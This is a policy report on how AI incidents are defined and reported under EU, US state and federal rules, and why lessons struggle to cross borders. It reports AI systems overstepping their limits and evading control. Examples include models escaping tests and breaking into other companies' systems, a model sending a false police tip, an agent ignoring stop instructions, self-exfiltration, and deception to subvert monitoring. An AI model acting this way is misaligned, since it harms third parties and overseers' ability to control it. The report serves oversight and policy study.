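# Learning from AI incidents across countries with different reporting rules

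## What incident reports are for and how a lesson reaches another country

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident report is a structured account of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It may come from the company that built the system, a business that uses it, an employee or a member of the public, and it goes to a body that oversees such systems, usually a government agency. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on similar reports for decades. The duty to report AI incidents is recent and differs from country to country.

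In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop AI systems or put them on the market, to report "serious incidents", which the Act defines by a list of harms. In the United States, state laws, beginning with California's, require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) to report "critical safety incidents" to state officials. In China, a regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI services to open a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government (Wei and Heim, 2026, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). A model published for download can be in use under all three sets of rules at the same time.

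### Incident, hazard and near miss

A common point of reference is the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be:

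- injury to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

Deliberate misuse counts as use. The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss could have caused harm but did not, so the OECD classifies it as a hazard.

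In the longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) define these terms differently. They use "hazard" only for a condition inside the system, such as a dangerous capability. The hazard becomes a "situation" once the system enters an environment where it could do harm. They count both near misses and harmful events as incidents. Their example of a near miss is a political deepfake that an AI system makes for a user and that social media platforms take down before it spreads.

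The disagreement determines how much a government hears about. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Legal definitions also differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that the EU's "serious incident" requires actual harm. California's "critical safety incident" also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* presents the shared definitions as common reference points for regulators in different countries. It leaves each regulator free to choose which incidents and hazards to address, so the definitions don't set a common threshold.

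### Three purposes that pull apart

Governments want incident reports for emergency warning, accountability and learning. A warning helps others stop a harm that is still spreading. Accountability means finding out who was responsible and imposing a penalty or correction. Learning means finding out why the failure happened so that others can prevent similar failures.

Suppose that an AI agent, a system that takes actions by itself over many steps, deletes a Portuguese hospital's appointment records. In the first hour, other hospitals need to know which product did it and which permission to switch off, even if the cause is still a guess. The regulator needs names, dates and proof that will stand up in a hearing, but can wait months for them. Engineers at other companies need a frank account from the developer. Its most useful detail might be that testers had twice seen the agent ignore an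 instruction to stop, and that managers released it anyway because a repair would have taken three weeks. The patients' lawyer could use that detail against the developer. A developer who expects the lawyer to get the account therefore has a strong reason to write only that the agent "behaved unexpectedly", which completes the form but gives other engineers nothing to learn from.

Fear of legal consequences is well documented in other fields. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of legal discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Some firms keep fewer records because they expect litigation. But giving up on accountability can also do harm. Wei and Heim also cite a study of American data breaches, in which compulsory reporting to state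 attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practice.

Reporting systems that try to serve both learning and accountability are rare, and the usual solution is to split reporting into separate channels. A company can file a short first notice, which it may amend later, so that the warning goes out without rushing the investigation. An agency with no power to punish can collect candid accounts, as NASA does for American aviation. Separate channels work less well across borders, because one government's promise of confidentiality does not bind another country's courts.

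### Why a fault in one country matters in others

Engineers can learn from a bridge collapse abroad about other bridges of the same design. An AI failure abroad can be more directly relevant, because one trained model can serve users in dozens of countries, and local hospitals and banks may be running the same model that failed. A fault in the model itself is probably present everywhere the model is used until the developer changes it or each user works around it.

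Other companies' models may also have the same fault. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, worked on many language models besides the one they were written for. It also considers an image model that readily produces synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. The suppliers of its training data should check their datasets for real abuse images, and businesses that built applications on the model should check their products. Most of these organizations could be outside the country where someone first noticed the problem.

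The same fault can do different damage in different places. One hospital may let an agent delete records while another lets it only read them. A filter that stops a dangerous request in English may miss it in Portuguese. Wei and Heim distinguish the hazard, which goes wherever the model goes, from the hazardous situation, which depends on local conditions. Their deepfake is a near miss in a country where platforms remove it within minutes, but it does harm in a country where they leave it up. The first country has a warning that the second needs, but if the first country's law counts only actual harm, nobody there has a duty to send it. A useful report therefore has to record the local conditions (the model version, the language, the permissions, and the safeguards that held or failed) as well as the fault.

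### The chain from event to lesson

Eight steps separate the deleted records in Portugal from a change of settings in, say, a Chilean hospital, and a national border can disrupt any of them. People have to detect the event, classify it, report it, pass the report on, investigate the cause, code the findings, pool them with others and return the lesson to those who can use it.

In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those who notice a problem often don't report it to the manufacturer. A European Commission poll, which Wei and Heim cite, found that 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. So a software reseller in Lisbon may receive the complaint while a developer in California holds the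 logs that would reveal an AI fault.

Classifying an event means deciding whether it meets a legal definition, and two countries can reach different answers from the same facts. If an agent uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring but does no damage, the incident may be reportable in California but not in the EU. The AI agent break-ins of 2026 had to be judged against several such definitions at once.

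A report then needs somebody to receive it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and foreign experts, covers 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. That assessment relies on public information, which shows what the rules are better than it shows how many companies follow them.

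An authority that receives an incident report does not necessarily pass it on. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), even within the EU, reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. Nuclear power has a working system in which national bodies pass reports to an international one. The International Atomic Energy Agency generally admits a country to its incident reporting system only once that country has a national system, and the national bodies filter out what is of purely local interest. An AI version built on that model would lack the national system it needs in Chile and Canada.

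An investigation into causes needs records of both the technical and the organisational context. Sidhu and colleagues describe the technical context as including user interactions, the agent's actions and changes to its permissions, and the organisational context as including design changes, approvals and documented safeguards. In the Portuguese case, the hospital holds its own settings and whatever its staff typed, including patient data that privacy law may prevent from leaving the country. The developer holds the model and the minutes of the meeting that approved its release. An investigator in either place may have no power to demand the records held in the other.

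Coding means assigning the findings to standard categories so that a search will find similar cases together. Some classification schemes for AI incidents sort by the cause of failure and others by the kind of harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, hosts several schemes, but its editors haven't applied any of them to every entry. If Portugal files the case under "excessive permissions" and Chile files a similar one under "disruption of health services", neither country will find the other's. Sidhu and colleagues think governments must eventually reconcile conflicting legal definitions, but they see no great problem in having several classification schemes, since each helps answer a different question. That seems right as long as each record carries codes for both cause and harm. Records can be hard to combine even within one country. In the US, 22 federal agencies run at least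 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

Pooling reports is the step with the fewest people assigned to it. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, every reporting duty requires one party to report on what it controls. No body has the job of comparing reports across models, so a failure that shows up only as a pattern across several of them "has no addressee anywhere in the sample". Pooled numbers can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count of incidents depends on people's readiness to report, the amount of use and the harm per use. A country with twice as many reports as its neighbour may have a more dangerous system, twice the users or a shorter reporting form. Telling these explanations apart requires exposure data (figures on how much people use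 the system), which nobody publishes for most kinds of AI harm.

The last step is to get the lesson to people who can act on it. Bommasani and colleagues call for mechanisms to route findings about a model's risks beyond its developer to the other affected companies, and suggest that reports of harm could use the same routes. A regulator usually knows the firms it supervises, but is much less likely to know that a hospital in Chile runs the same agent with the same permission switched on.

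### Who reports, and seven design choices

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three kinds of reporting. Under mandatory reporting, organisations must report certain incidents as regulations direct. Under voluntary reporting, individuals and groups may choose to report, often with guidelines. Citizen reporting is similar to voluntary reporting, but the reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog organisations. CSET recommends using all three together because each has gaps on its own. Voluntary reporting in American healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Mandatory reporting can also miss incidents, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

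Whether to require reports is one of seven choices that Wei and Heim identify in the design of any reporting system. They drew the list from nine American industries, so it describes systems inside one country. Each choice can also cause problems when two countries exchange information, as the right-hand column suggests.

| Design dimension | Options | What can happen when two countries differ |
|---|---|---|
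| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | A frank account written for engineers becomes evidence for a fine abroad |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | An agency finds no counterpart to write to |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | A case of discrimination has no category in a system built for physical accidents |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | One side sends near misses and gets only disasters in return |
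| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Differences in the law look like differences in safety |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential, anonymous | Foreign investigators cannot put follow-up questions to the source |
| Action after the report | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | A confidential report becomes public in the other country |

Proposals for AI incident reporting have often skipped some of these choices. Wei and Heim checked 30 articles on the subject and found that only three covered all seven. Twenty-one did not cover whether reporters would be anonymous, 18 did not specify whether reporting would be mandatory, and 14 did not cover what should happen after a report arrived.

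Even a carefully designed reporting scheme can attract few participants. American railway regulators modelled a confidential scheme for reporting close calls on the aviation one and had NASA run it too. The aviation scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975, but only 23 of some 800 railway companies joined the railway scheme, and a few of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be easier to recruit, because the companies compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.

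## Reporting an AI incident in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models. A system is the finished product that a hospital or bank uses, and a general-purpose model is a component that can perform many tasks in many products. Article 73 requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to report incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national agency that enforces product safety rules. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Neither duty covers an incident in which the system is not high-risk and the model is not among the most powerful.

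### Which duties apply now

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys.

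Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the duty to report is in force. However, it covers little or nothing until December 2027. This is an inference from reading the two chapters together and is not stated in any official text. Even after that date, a system already on the market stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

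The guidance on Article 73 is unfinished too, although the Act required it by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced a draft and a reporting form that September and invited comments until 7 November. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version since, and several lists in the draft still end in a placeholder.

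The duty on model providers has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty.

### High-risk systems: Article 73

Whether anyone must report the deleted appointment records in Portugal depends first on what the hospital's agent was for. An agent that only books appointments is probably not high-risk, but one that also ranks emergency patients by urgency is high-risk because emergency triage is on the list of sensitive uses.

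There must also be a serious incident. The Omnibus did not change that definition, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these harms:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
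- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply these headings. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts a person in hospital or prolongs their stay. Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. A disruption is irreversible if it destroys essential records, including patient data, that nobody can reliably restore. So if the Portuguese hospital had a working backup, the deletion is not reportable as a disruption of infrastructure, no matter how long the clinics were idle. If staff don't yet know whether they can recover the data, the provider should still send an initial report under the draft.

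The heading on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so read literally it would cover every small breach. The draft narrows it to large-scale infringements that significantly interfere with rights in the EU's Charter. This would include a credit-scoring system that rejects people from certain neighbourhoods, but apparently not one wrongly refused loan. Elsewhere, however, the draft uses a single refused loan to illustrate indirect harm.

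Under the draft, an AI failure counts as a cause if the harm probably would not have happened in the same form without it. The failure can cause harm indirectly through a human decision, as when a system classes a patient as low risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes harm from users' unexpected errors but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen. If hospital staff gave the agent permission to delete records, the provider may call that an unexpected error, while the hospital may call it foreseeable. The provider decides first, and it has an obvious interest in blaming the hospital.

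The provider, wherever it is based, files the report with the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. A deployer such as the hospital must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

The Omnibus added an exception, Article 75(1a), for systems that now come under the AI Office. These are mainly systems whose maker also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. Their providers report serious incidents to the AI Office instead of to national authorities. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. The AI Office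 must promptly pass the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated. If a Californian company with a representative in Dublin supplied the triage system, the AI Office would send the report to Ireland. The new paragraph does not require anyone to send it to Portugal, where the harm occurred.

### The most powerful models: Article 55

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model falls into this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of these models must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not set a deadline in days or specify what a report must contain.

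Those details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and companies may sign to show that they comply. More than twenty have signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. Meta declined. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the incident rules. Under *Article 55*, a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

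Under the Code, a signatory's first report gives:

- the dates of the incident;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the model involved and the evidence of its involvement;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which examines why the failure happened. It covers the outputs that led to the harm, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also describes connected patterns, such as near misses, but only as background to an incident that is already reportable.

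The company must report an incident if its model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the harm, or if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that it did. Incidents can be hard for the company to discover because complaints often go no further than the reseller. Signatories therefore agree to look for incidents in media and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents directly to them.

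The Commission has published a form for these reports. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This is weaker protection than a safe harbour, which would limit penalties or the legal use of the report against the company that filed it.

### Reporting clocks, follow-up and fines

| | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Most powerful models (Code of Practice) |
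|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident | the company learns of its model's involvement |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | no separate clock |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other listed harms | 15 days | 15 days |
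| Updates | an incomplete first report is allowed | at least every 4 weeks until resolved |
| Final report | required after an incomplete one, no deadline | within 60 days of resolution |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can't miss the deadline because its investigation is unfinished. The article leaves unclear when the time limit starts if a deployer, such as a hospital, takes a week to tell the provider about an incident. Its wording mentions the deployer's awareness "where applicable", while the draft guidance usually counts from when the provider becomes aware.

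A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states at once. According to the draft, the two-day deadline applies to such an infringement only if it is also a serious incident. This is the only case in Article 73 where harm in several countries shortens the deadline.

After reporting, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The draft's examples include software updates and changes to log files. A provider can still install a repair within the hour if it informs the authority first.

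Fines for failing to report an incident depend on who enforces the duty. The Act caps most fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, but it does not list Article 73 among the provisions that cap covers, so member states set their own penalties for providers that breach it. For systems under the AI Office, the Omnibus allows fines at that level for breaking any applicable provision, including Article 73.

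Providers of the most powerful models also face fines of up to 3% of turnover. Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. Tech Policy Press is therefore right to list removal among the AI Office's formal powers. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told the news service MLex (2026) that the office cannot restrict a model from the European market, and he has a point, because the Commission relies on the fine to enforce its request.

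### The dispute over scope

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an internal test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the AI Office, though the law may not have required it to.

On a narrow reading, the break-in was not a "serious incident", because Article 3(49) does not list break-ins among the harms that qualify. The closest listed harm is serious harm to property, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that "property" appears to mean physical objects here. The draft guidance on high-risk systems also suggests this, since it refers to repair costs and purchase prices, which fit a damaged machine better than a copied database.

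Bastians and Herbosch favour a wider reading of "serious incident". Lawmakers originally wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose. They added the rules on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 but never adapted the definition. The Commission's guidelines on these models count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. The reports exist to tell regulators about systemic risks, and the EU's Court of Justice interprets a provision by its purpose and context as well as its wording.

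Even the guidelines are ambiguous, because they refer to breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", which could mean only attacks on the model. But one of their examples is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of a secure environment, so the model itself can evidently cause the breach. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the phrase arguably covers a model that attacks someone else.

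Neither the guidelines nor the Code binds companies or courts. The Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. The guidelines still matter a great deal, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models, and it has said it will follow its own reading. The wider reading fits the purpose of the duty better. But a company facing a fine would argue that it cannot be punished for not reporting something outside the statute's definition, and a court might agree.

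Whether companies must report incidents from internal tests is also disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before release. On this reading, an unreleased model that misbehaves in a laboratory is outside the Act, so the company does not have to file a report.

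The first reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a model that has broken out of its test is operating in the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told MLex that the Act cannot be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" in such cases. Second, the Commission told MLex that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge this case by case. Its 2024 explanation of the Act supports this, since the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. Third, Bastians and Herbosch argue that when a released model is involved in an incident, the report must also cover any unreleased model that played a significant role.

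One weakness in the Commission's argument is that the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the Union, which does not easily cover a test run in San Francisco. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, considers a case-by-case approach insufficient "for legal certainty". He thinks the Act will need updating if the exemption turns out to be as broad as some fear.

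Companies are already making these decisions. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident at RubyGems, a registry of software packages. Bastians and Herbosch suspect that legal uncertainty was part of the reason, but we can't tell from one missing report which interpretation the company relied on. They want the AI Office to amend its guidelines to state that attacks by models count, and to clarify whether near misses do. They also suggest that the AI Office promise to treat companies that report everything as acting in good faith.

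### When another EU law takes the report

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider of a system on the list of sensitive uses has to report only breaches of fundamental rights if it is already subject to an equivalent EU reporting duty. The draft guidance applies this exception to AI that manages electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or digital infrastructure, because two EU laws on critical services already require incident reports in those sectors. One of them, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notice. Financial firms have reporting duties under a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act.

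If an AI system for rationing electricity blacks out a city, the operator reports the blackout under NIS2. If the same system cuts off poor districts first because it uses household income as a proxy, that breaches fundamental rights and falls under Article 73 of the AI Act.

Oddly, under the draft's interpretation, the two-day deadline for reporting damage to critical infrastructure would hardly ever apply to the AI that manages infrastructure. The interpretation also goes beyond the text of the Act, which relieves *providers* that already have an equivalent duty. Under NIS2, that duty may fall on the electricity company that uses the software and not on the firm that sold it. The blackout would then appear in cybersecurity files, and anyone looking for similar AI failures would have to know to search there.

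Reporting duties under Article 73 of the EU AI Act also depend on the type of product. For AI in medical devices, providers must report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations under Article 73. The article does not cover AI in cars, aircraft or ships. The Omnibus also removed AI in machinery from its scope and requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

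Other reporting duties can apply on top of the AI Act. A leak of personal data may have to be reported under data protection law. Since 11 September 2026, the law described in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* has also required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. In the draft guidance, the Commission promised to explain later how these duties fit together.

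### What the authorities do with a report

A market surveillance authority has seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures, which can include ordering a withdrawal or recall. If the report concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them. It must also notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident, even if it takes no action.

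It is less certain whether other member states then hear about it. The Act refers to the procedure behind the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, through which national authorities see one another's warnings. That procedure was designed for measures against products, such as recalls, and it is unclear how it would handle a report that led to no such measure. The draft guidance should have settled this, but its entire entry on the Commission's role reads "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

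Article 55, which covers the most powerful models, sets no seven-day deadline and does not require the AI Office to forward the information it receives. Article 78's confidentiality rules also cover that information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent external investigation to establish the cause.

Neither article requires authorities to publish lessons. The European AI Board, in which member states are represented, may review how incident reporting works, but it has no duty to tell hospitals what went wrong elsewhere. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, with the companies' names and any penalty. A report that leads to no proceedings can therefore leave no public record, even if it contains information another hospital needed.

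## Reporting an AI incident in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. At the end of November 2026, no federal law clearly required companies to report that an AI model had escaped their control (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The duty to report comes from state laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) both take effect on 1 January 2027.

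The federal government has issued demands and advice since October 2026, but neither has the force of law. They followed a summer in which several companies' AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Some products do have a federal reporting duty. Carmakers, for example, must report crashes to the road safety agency, but that duty covers the car, not the AI model inside it.

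### Three state laws

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds.

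| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| Usual clock | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
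| Penalty | up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | similar | similar, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement |

In California, a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't. Larger developers can be fined up to $1 million, depending on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine. In the EU, a company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million for failing to report.

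California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which can be long after it happened. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Even if the tip had been reportable in California, the 15 days would not have started until September, so a company that monitors its models less closely has longer after an incident to report it.

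Some companies may never discover what their models did. Johnson reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened that summer.

### Why so few events qualify

By the end of November 2026, no escape had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Fischer and Presta. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California. The text of the Californian law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four events:

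- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output);
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

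Under the first heading, the theft of a model is reportable only if somebody is hurt. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which does include a theft that leads only to property damage.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and the law exempts lawful activity by the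 federal government.

The law does not define "a single incident", which could cause trouble when harm is spread over many countries. Suppose the same faulty agent does $20 million of damage at each of 100 hospitals. The total is $2 billion, but whether this is one incident or 100 depends on whether one counts the fault or its effects.

A loss of control is reportable if it injures even one person, but the law does not define "loss of control" either. If the Portuguese hospital's agent ignored a command to stop deleting appointments, and a patient was harmed by missing treatment, the case for reporting is strong. If the agent acted while nobody was watching but only used permissions that staff had given it, the developer could argue that nobody lost control. If no patient was hurt, this category does not apply, however long the clinics stayed shut. The law does not restrict where the injury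 happens, so an injury in Portugal seems to count as much as one in California.

Deception is the only category that doesn't require harm, but several conditions must all be met. The model must deceive its developer, so deceiving the hospital is not enough. An agent that escapes through a software flaw may not have deceived anyone. If it then hid its tracks, the developer still has to judge its own model and decide whether the episode showed a materially increased risk of a catastrophe.

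SB 53 is broader than EU law in one respect, because it refers to a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. A report must also state whether the incident involved internal use, so the European dispute over unreleased models hardly arises in California. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

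The high bar has political origins. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, after the industry opposed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

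### The White House's demand for immediate disclosure

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during a test. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load. Hoefer writes that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding that developers report such events immediately and promptly fix any damage. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's preferred term for advanced AI.

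The Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, but its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a reporting process. The process is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, but it started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027.

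Michael has promised to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. The threat is credible, since CSIS reports that a federal directive in June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models. But an export ban would also harm a company's foreign customers, including hospitals that had no part in its failure to report an incident.

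### Control incidents and control near misses

The day after the task force met, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a control incident has these elements:

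- one or more AI agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them to take;
- the actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit;
- those measures exist to define the agent's task or to ensure human oversight.

A control incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

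Both definitions cover far more than state law does. The visa applications caused no deaths and cost little, so they fall far below California's threshold for harm, but Hoefer thinks they closely resemble a control incident. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computers causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident.

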